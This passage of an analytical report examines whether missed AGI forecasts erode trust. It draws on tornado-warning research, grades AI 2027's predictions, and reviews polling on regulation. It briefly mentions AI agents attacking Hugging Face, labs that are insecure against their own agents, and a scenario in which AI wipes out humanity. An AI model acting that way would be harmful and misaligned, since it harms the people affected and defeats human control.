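| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted and followed the computer with the lowest threshold, a 10% chance of freezing, less than the one with a 20% threshold. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation for trust and half of one for compliance. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes the researchers' conclusion that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor to noncompliance with weather warnings". Part of the drop in compliance was sensible, though, because advice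 to salt at a 10% chance was too cautious.

Fewer false alarms helped only up to a point. With a 40% threshold, the computer missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and students no longer followed its advice, even though they said they trusted its forecasts slightly more than the others. Missed freezes also cost much more than false alarms. A student who always obeyed the computer that warned most often would have finished with $14,000, which is $1,000 less than with the best advice, while a student who always obeyed the one that warned least often would have finished with nothing.

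Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of a freeze. Adding the probability worked better than reducing false alarms. Among students whose computer used the 20% threshold, seeing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of a night's decision from about $1,050 to $991. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, an only marginally significant difference. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without showing the probability eliminated 11 false alarms but made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

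People can trust an honest probability and still think it is too low to act on. In an earlier version of the task, LeClerc found that when the chance of a freeze was about 17% to 23%, students who saw the probability salted less than those who saw only a temperature, even though salting was still worthwhile.

A later experiment compared false alarms with missed events. In 2023, Katharina Hembach-Stunden and two colleagues asked people online to spend points on protection against extreme seasons over ten rounds. According to Nautilus, people whose forecasts were prone to false alarms spent less on protection than people with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whatever the forecast, because they no longer trusted forecasts that they would be safe.

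### Why the results differ

These researchers measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted the dead and injured, Trainor and colleagues asked people about a storm a few weeks earlier, and Lim and colleagues asked about past storms and future intentions. Stated intentions may be unreliable, because people often say they will do the responsible thing next time. Surveys also miss people who ignored a warning and died, but Simmons and Sutter's data include them.

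But the two large surveys disagree even about reported behaviour. In the smaller one, a ten-point rise in the local false-alarm ratio went with 18% lower odds of acting. In the larger one, it went with 3% to 6% higher odds, and the margins of error extend only to a fall of about 6%, so chance alone is not a good explanation for the disagreement. The larger survey may have missed a real effect because its measure of false alarms was poor. The average county had only about 13 warnings in five years, and for about 30% of respondents every local warning had been false. A county with three warnings and no tornadoes has a ratio of 100%, even though its residents have experienced only three false alarms. In the smaller survey, the apparent effect of false alarms may instead reflect other differences between the 17 places it covered.

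Results may also depend on whether researchers use the actual or the perceived false alarm ratio. A study of Nebraska undergraduates found that those who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues found in the Southeast. Perceptions may reflect people's attitudes as much as their experience. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. So distrust may lead people to notice false alarms, as well as result from them.

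It is also unclear how the actual false alarm ratio could affect people who are so wrong about it. They might learn from experience without being able to estimate the ratio accurately, in which case surveys of perceptions would miss most of the cry-wolf effect. Or the ratio might only be correlated with something else about those counties that causes the effect. Existing studies don't settle which explanation is right.

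People also disagree with meteorologists about what a false alarm is. The weather service counts a warning as false if a tornado touches down just outside the warned area or after the warning has expired. Someone who sees the damage in the next county might call it a narrow escape. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, about 41% described it as a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen as predicted. Another 35% described it as an unjustified warning, and some of them spoke of mistakes or lies. A few said that tornado warnings are never false alarms.

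In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London, Brenda Mackie concludes that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning, so explaining the error seems to help. She distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones, and notes that warnings for hazards with high false alarm ratios have been less effective over time at prompting people to act. Her view is more worrying than that of Trainor and colleagues, who found that most research up to 2015 showed no cry-wolf effect, although several recent tornado studies had begun to show one.

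The evidence suggests that false alarms make people somewhat less likely to heed later warnings. Both the casualty data and the experiments support this, and the null results come mostly from surveys, which measure behaviour less well. But many people ignore warnings for other reasons. In 2008, about 40% of Gulf Coast residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed home for Hurricane Ike, after officials had warned of "certain death".

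### How far this carries over to AGI

Missed AGI dates will be much more visible than false tornado warnings. The weather service doesn't announce that a warning was false, and most people seem not to keep count. Opponents of AI regulation have a strong incentive to bring up a missed date, and tornado warnings have no comparable opponents. If people underestimate how many tornado warnings are false partly because nobody points them out, the cry-wolf effect should be stronger for AGI predictions.

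Tornado forecasters can also regain credibility when their warnings prove correct. About one warning in four is followed by a tornado, and people see the damage on the news. AGI forecasters have no such successes because AGI has not yet arrived. The siren in Carnation is a closer comparison, because the dam has never failed and residents have heard the alarm only during tests and mistakes. JungKyu Rhys Lim, who led the southeastern surveys, told Nautilus that how people respond to tornadoes in a region used to them may be a poor guide to how they would respond to an unprecedented dam breach. AGI forecasters can partly make up for their lack of past successes by correctly predicting smaller steps, as Daniel Kokotajlo did in his 2021 scenario.

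The burden of responding to a warning matters too. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. That is less than an hour per person per year, and many people ignored the warnings. Pausing AI development would be a far greater burden.

A small loss of trust may not change whether people support a cheap precaution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed date lowers a legislator's estimate of the danger from 30% to 20%. The legislator should still support a precaution that costs a twentieth of the harm it would prevent, since it is worthwhile at any estimate above 5%, but should now oppose one that costs a quarter of that harm, which is worthwhile only above 25%. A missed date is therefore more likely to reduce support for a pause than for a cheaper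 measure such as better monitoring. The hurricane studies are a partial counterexample, since many people kept evacuating despite the expense, but they were protecting their own families from a danger they had seen before.

Other differences should weaken the effect. A county can have several false tornado warnings in a year, while an AGI forecast for 2027 can miss only once. This difference helps a group less if it often revises its date, because some people, like Sriram Krishnan in 2025, treat a revision as another false alarm. Forecasters who publish their reasoning can also explain a miss, which Mackie's conclusion suggests would help.

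A missed AGI date might also resemble a warning followed by a tornado in the next county, rather than by no tornado at all. If AI is doing much of the world's programming by 2028, supporters may call the forecast a near miss while opponents call it a false alarm, and nobody can officially decide which it was. The effect on the forecasters' credibility could then be small among people who already trusted them and large among those who didn't.

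It is less clear whether having many rival forecasters helps. Tornado warnings all come from one agency, so people who stop trusting it have no equivalent alternative. Someone who loses faith in one AI forecaster can listen to another with a better record, but only if they can tell the two apart.

One famous missed date will probably do more damage than one false tornado warning, but much less than the fable suggests. Trainor and colleagues' estimates imply that a ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio would cut a 40% chance of acting on a warning to about 35%. In the earlier two-period example with a 20% chance of early arrival, waiting became the better choice only if a miss cut people's response by more than half. But a single miss takes a forecaster known for one date from having no record to having been wrong every time. None of these studies measured a change that large, so they can't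 rule out a bigger loss.

Forecasters could also lose credibility by staying silent. If experts who privately expect AGI soon say nothing and it arrives, their silence will have been a missed alarm, which was the more expensive mistake in the salting experiment. People in Hembach-Stunden's experiment could respond to missed alarms by protecting themselves in the next round, but people who fear an AI takeover doubt that they would get another chance.

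Pollsters could use the AI Futures Project's forecast to measure the effect directly. In 2027, they could ask a large group of people whether they have heard the forecast and whether they would support a pause if researchers warned that AGI was a year away. They could ask the same people again in 2028 if AGI hasn't arrived. A larger fall in support among those who had heard the forecast would be the first direct evidence that a missed AGI date makes people less willing to support a pause.

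## How published AI forecasts have fared so far

*AI 2027* made many smaller predictions about 2025 and 2026, and most of those can now be checked. It can't have missed its main date yet, because 2027 hasn't begun. The team moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which gives some evidence of how much credibility forecasters lose when they change their dates.

### What *AI 2027* got right and wrong

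The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI agents to speed up its own research. Clumsy personal assistants appear in mid-2025, and AI automates much of the company's coding in 2026. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any person, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence. In one of the story's two endings, the race with China continues and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down in time to keep control. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected superhuman AI to have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution.

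In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 by pace, so a change that took eight months instead of the predicted six would score 75%. Overall progress scored about 65%. At that pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario puts in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the score to between 70% and 90%.

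| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company has revenue of $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were at most about two months apart |
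| China merges its AI projects and rushes to obtain computing power by mid-2026 | The group had seen no sign of this by August |
| The leading company is secure against criminal gangs and disloyal staff by mid-2026 | The group thought OpenAI and Anthropic weren't secure against their own AI agents |

Some of the improvement between February and August came from a change in what the group counted. In August it dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had been far off. The new score may be a better guide to recent progress, but it isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

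The lowest score in February, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, a team member said this was mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point, and now thought AI had been helping researchers less in early 2025 than it had assumed when writing the scenario. The team considers public attention its biggest error, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no growing interest in AI. It suspects the survey was a bad choice, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier.

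In *AI 2027*, as in his 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo did better on technology and revenue than on governments and the public. The team graded its own predictions and had to decide which ones to count and how to average them. A harsher grader could point out that the China storyline in *AI 2027* hasn't happened, which matters for anyone who used the scenario to argue about a race between states.

### How the dates moved

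The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces years of AGI forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Here AGI means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which at least matches top experts at virtually every mental task. In 2026 the group gave more prominence to an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is AI so capable that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

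The dates in the table are medians, except in the last row.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 (Lifland), August 2025 (Kokotajlo) | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
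| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

Lifland's AGI forecast moved much earlier between January and November. In January, his median date for AGI was the start of 2035. By November, he and his colleagues put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The date columns alone make the forecasters' change over those months look larger than it was, because the forecasters expect an Automated Coder well before AGI.

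Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give several reasons for the first shortening. They now thought that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half, because METR had revised its tests and newer models were doing well on them. Kokotajlo had also thought that an Automated Coder would need to manage tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. If task length doubles every four months, that change alone moves his forecast for the Automated Coder about six months earlier.

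In August the group also agreed that all its forecasts would assume AI advances as fast as technically possible. Some members had already been assuming this, while others had been predicting what would happen in the world, including any slowdown by governments. Brendan Halstead joined them with a median of January 2029 for the Automated Coder. Lifland thought there was a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070, so his median of 2030 was not a confident prediction of that year.

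The November forecast followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used the report to calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The surprise could mean that AI is improving faster than the model predicted, or that METR's estimate is too high. The group mostly attributed the surprise to a fault in the model, but hadn't identified the fault.

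Over a longer period, Kokotajlo and Lifland have mostly moved their dates closer. Kokotajlo's median went from around 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by the end of 2020, and Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 at the start of 2024. Their forecasts, at least, don't fit the common complaint that AGI is always the same number of years away. But a date that moves years later and then years earlier within eighteen months is a poor basis for a plan that works only if the date is right.

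### How the press and officials treated the later dates

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus announced that the doomsday scenario had been officially postponed. He complained that podcasters close to the White House had promoted *AI 2027* without letting him answer it, and that the country had built its AI policy and much of its economy around a myth. In the same post, he reported that Sriram Krishnan was angry, which is the only public sign that an official held the revision against the group.

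The press noticed about six weeks later, when the group released a new forecasting model. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) said the "doomer scenario" had moved to 2030. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "leading AI doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end.

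The AI Futures Project thought several of these stories contained serious mistakes. Some implied that the team had been confident about 2027, and some compared its old most likely year with a new median. Comparing 2027 with Kokotajlo's median of December 2030 suggests a delay of nearly four years, but his own median had moved by about two and a half. Several newspapers also attributed to him a date from the group's website that was based on Lifland's assumptions.

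The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. When a reader of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* asked whether the group had sought corrections, a team member replied that they had written to every publication's contact address. Only one publication answered, and it denied that anything was wrong. Careful reporting didn't entirely solve the problem, because readers still saw the headline first. The Irish Examiner explained that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected AGI later, but it ran the article under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

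The group doesn't seem to have lost its audience because of the bad press. In July 2026, Axios got an early look at the group's next essay, and in September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. In November, Mother Jones put him first on a list of influential voices without mentioning that he had moved his date back. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the defence news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive the following year.

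This is encouraging for people who publish dated forecasts, but it is a weak test of the cry-wolf effect. The group revised its date more than a year before it arrived, and AI then improved quickly enough to make the original warning look more plausible. The attack on Hugging Face also gave journalists and senators a new reason to call the group. If AI at the start of 2028 is much as it is now, the group will face a harder test. It is also impossible to know how many invitations never came because someone had read in January that the forecaster had changed his mind.

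### Whether forecasters expected too much

Marcus and Krishnan took the later dates as a sign that people had oversold AI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and came to the opposite conclusion. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and Todd thinks they were only slightly wrong.

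Revenue is the clearest example of forecasts being too cautious, because it avoids disputes about what benchmarks measure. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion a year in July. Even *AI 2027* was too low, putting the largest AI company's revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

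Forecasters did worse on mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted it in July 2025, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy".

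Todd has an interest in finding that company hype about AI was roughly right. He founded 80,000 Hours, and many readers accused him of believing the hype after he published an article in March 2025 arguing there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He does report his own mistakes. For example, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He also thinks his guess of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

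Other evidence suggests that "almost everyone" is an overstatement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. The respondents' forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. But it was too high on SWE-bench Verified, where the AI Futures Project gives the forecast as 88% and the result as 81%. People who answer a survey about AI benchmarks probably follow the subject closely, which may be why they did better than Todd's superforecasters.

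### Company leaders' deadlines

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to 18. An event could therefore take up to three times as long as promised. If the same factor applied to a forecast of AGI in two years, AGI might take six, and a government would have time for a treaty instead of only an emergency pause. Todd's evidence covers 18 months, so nobody yet knows whether the same factor applies to longer forecasts.

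In March 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. Todd's rule would extend that deadline to 18 months. Whether the forecast came true depends heavily on how one reads its wording. A listener at the time would reasonably have taken him to mean code in general, not just Anthropic's, and on that reading he missed his deadline.

Amodei's larger prediction can soon be checked. In early 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had described this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Redwood Research tried to work out the steps this would require and concluded that the prediction was unlikely to come true. AI has since produced mathematics that might win prizes, but the definition also covers biology, engineering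 and writing. By February 2026, Amodei had become less definite about the date.

Other leaders have a mixed record too. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. The AI Futures Project, which had made a similar prediction, later judged that coding agents took off while general-purpose assistants struggled to find users, so Altman was about half right. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human the following year, or within two years. That forecast falls outside Todd's 18 months, and it was much too early on any ordinary reading. By the time *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within about five years, and those forecasts run until 2030.

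### How AI does on real work

Tests and revenue may both overstate what AI can do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does its developers' own work. At Google, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the task length for the same success rate is about 16 minutes, after Naam raised the estimate to allow for unclear or impossible tasks.

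Forecasters who extrapolate from test scores get much longer times, roughly nine hours (33 times OpenAI's figure) and six hours (41 times Google's). The original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too long. Naam thinks tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, unlike messy real work.

Some of the gap comes from measuring different things. METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The *AI 2027* team had also warned that times on tests and in real work might differ a lot. But Naam is right that a tenfold difference doesn't explain an error of more than a hundredfold.

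Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI's task length in real work doubled every four months, it would reach the level that forecasters claim for today in about 20 months, but if it doubled once a year, that would take five years. Naam reports that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or the METR trend implied. This is the most important part of his case, but it rests on a few months of data from one company. Staff might also have given the models harder or vaguer tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

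OpenAI published these data in November as an update to figures it had released in September. It also checked whether its models were improving faster than before. According to Mother Jones, it found only a small increase on a measure similar to the one behind METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace. AI was probably still useful to OpenAI's researchers, since many of them were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day, and a company is unlikely to spend that much for no benefit.

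The two companies' results could both be right. Naam points out that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other resources explained much of the acceleration. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, suspects that Anthropic's researchers simply had more computing power for experiments. If so, the group's November forecast overstates how much AI is speeding up its own development.

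Tadepalli also argues that even a correct report on AI research would leave open whether AI would then quickly surpass experts in other fields. People with long timelines usually accept that AI may automate AI research, but they doubt this second step because it would require data that are slow to collect. METR studied only the automation of AI research. This is a serious objection to the group's estimate of a 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028, but less so to its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

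### Growth, jobs and AGI

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, accepts that people who said AI would improve very quickly have been right. He finds this puzzling because the growth, job losses and changes to daily life that many of them expected have not appeared. Todd agrees that there have been no large effects on the economy or employment, but says that most forecasters, including him, hadn't expected any by now. Most forecasters slightly underestimated how widely people would use AI, expecting it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%.

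Whether the missing effects count as a failed forecast therefore depends on who made the forecast and what period it covered. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, but someone who heard only "one year" would think he had been wrong.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four still open or too early to grade. Aschenbrenner had expected freely available models to fall far behind those of the leading labs, and they didn't. This undermines his plan for a national project, because the United States can't use a long lead to make time for safety research if anyone can download a model that is nearly as good.

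Most of the forecasts that can already be scored are about test results and revenue, and people with short timelines have done well on those. That record justifies some trust, but success in forecasting test scores is only modest evidence about AGI, especially if performance on real work lags as far behind test scores as Naam thinks. The forecasts of AGI itself are still unresolved. The first of *AI 2027*'s large claims to come due is an AI that programs better than any person, which the scenario puts in March 2027.

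## Whether imminence changes public support for regulation

Voters may not demand regulation when they hear that AGI is near, even if the forecast is accurate. Many campaigners expect that they will. In March 2024, political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested a version of this idea and found almost no effect.

### An experiment with three dates

For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many jobs, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group read nothing about timing. Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own jobs and other people's, rated how worried they were, and gave their views on policies such as a universal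 basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

In Menon and Zhang's experiment, forecasts with earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of any of the policies. The three groups that read a forecast were, when combined, somewhat more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy views didn't differ.

According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 text raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount on its own. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found a distant date more believable. If so, the dates that call for the fastest action are also the hardest to believe. But they didn't test how credible people found the experts. A significant effect for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 also don't show that the two effects differ,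 since one could fall just above the significance threshold and the other just below it.

The experiment could have missed a small effect on policy views. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. If a forecast persuaded 3% of the public, the experiment would probably not have detected the change, though it could matter in a close vote.

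It is also weak evidence about the effect of warnings of an AI takeover. The texts were about jobs, and retraining would do little for someone who expects humans to lose control of AI in two years. Participants read one short text, whereas someone following the news in 2026 might hear the same warning from a Nobel laureate, a senator and a colleague. They also took part before AI agents were doing much paid programming, and more than two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A forecast of transformative AI by 2026 may have sounded absurd in March 2024, while a forecast for 2028 no longer does.

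Other experiments have changed policy views without giving a date. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain direct exposure to generative AI. Those participants didn't feel more at risk and came to like the technology more, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policies. The researchers concluded that people were thinking about society rather than their own interests. A 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko, summarised in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), found that presenting automation as job replacement raised support for AI regulation among people who knew more about technology. Campaigners may therefore do better to explain AI's effects than to stress how soon they will come.

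### Headlines about extinction

Predictions of short timelines often come with warnings of catastrophe. Critics such as the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender say these warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Between February and June 2024, they ran all three in the United States and the second in Britain as well.

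Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and showed a control group none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in content rather than tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much impact they would have.

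The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

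Only the two effects on existential harm and the first experiment's +0.18 were statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The −0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the third experiment, which was the largest. Whatever headlines they saw, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe.

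These results are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about biased algorithms or lost jobs, but they don't show that legislators or newspapers can give both subjects enough time. For example, a committee that holds one AI hearing a year and spends it on superintelligence will neglect deepfakes, even if all its members still worry about them.

The experiments also don't show whether alarming headlines increase support for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI policy in the second experiment, but the article's main text reports no result for it. Their headlines varied the kind of danger rather than its date, so they can't show whether imminence changes support, which Menon and Zhang left unresolved.

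### What the public already expected

A forecast can't change many minds if people already believe it. In the Sentience Institute's nationally representative 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the median US adult expected AGI within two years and superintelligence within five. That put AGI at 2025 or sooner, earlier than the forecast in *AI 2027*, which was published that year.

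But the survey didn't define AGI, and some respondents may have had in mind something like a better ChatGPT. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) described the milestone instead, asking a random sample of Swedes in 2024 whether AI would lead to machines that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only 28% of the 1,026 who answered thought it ever would, and most of those expected it to take more than 20 years. Oddly, a larger share of respondents (34%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Swedes may differ from Americans, but many people probably don't have a settled timeline that a forecast could shorten.

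In the 2023 AIMS survey, 69% of respondents supported a six-month pause on AI development and 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. The Sentience Institute inferred that policymakers should expect more support for legislation if people think such systems will arrive within five years.

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, 64% wanted an immediate pause, and 49% expected AI as good as human experts within two years.

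By then, the two years that the median American in 2023 expected AGI to take were over or nearly over. The forecast seems to have been wrong without reducing public support for regulation, although the surveys asked about different milestones.

Wording affects all these figures. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported regulation that slows AI down, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. These figures total more than 100%, so some people must have agreed with whichever statement they saw. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) contains the descriptions of advanced AI that the Future of Life Institute's pollster gave respondents. One included the claim that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Everyone received the same descriptions, so the poll can't show how much support they added.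 Respondents also favored regulating AI like software almost as much as regulating it like medicines, though the burdens would be very different.

### Why the correlation proves little

These surveys don't establish that people want regulation because they think AGI is near. At least 24% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents wanted heavy regulation without expecting expert-level AI within two years, since 73% wanted the regulation and only 49% had that expectation. So about a third or more of the supporters either had some other reason or were worried enough by a longer timeline.

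Even if people with short timelines support regulation more, something else could explain both views. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they understood what current AI can do. Among high scorers, 86% thought expert-level AI would be developed, compared with 59% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to want strong regulation, and 79% of them thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. People who follow AI closely may hold both views because of what they have read, and telling other people a date won't give them the rest of that knowledge.

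People's attitudes toward AI could also influence their beliefs about timelines. A person who already dislikes AI may pay more attention to alarming news and conclude that AGI is near.

Bullock and colleagues analysed the AIMS data and found that people who saw greater risks from AI, or who trusted the government more, were more likely to favour both slowing AI down and banning some of it. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to favour these measures. This is also a correlation, but it suggests why a date alone might do little to change support for regulation. A voter can believe AGI will arrive in 2028 and still oppose a new regulator because they don't trust the government to run it.

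### Polls after the incidents of 2026

By October 2026, Americans had heard about the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon's resignation and calls from company leaders for a slowdown. Large majorities wanted the government to do more.

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Harris poll reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters supported regulation by a bipartisan agency. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and found 58% opposed to companies building superintelligent AI.

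Most of the large apparent rise between the 2023 AIMS survey and the AP-NORC poll in the share of people who think AI development is too fast could come from how the pollsters handled undecided people. In the AIMS survey, 49% of respondents thought development was too fast and 19% were uncertain, while the answers in the AP-NORC poll leave almost no room for people without an opinion. Among AIMS respondents who had an opinion, about 60% thought development was too fast.

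People still worry most about the more familiar dangers of AI. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in mid-October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Yet two-thirds, including 54% of Republicans, thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Many people evidently want more regulation without seeing a high risk of extinction, so their support doesn't depend on the most alarming forecasts.

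### Support without priority

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI rose from 60% to 66% between December 2025 and October 2026. Over the same period, the share who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% to 21%, still below the shares who chose inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%), and healthcare (41%).

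Survey respondents can support regulation along with lower prices and better hospitals. Asking them to choose five issues forces them to leave something out. Voters in the November midterm elections had to weigh every issue at once. About four in ten called the economy the most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

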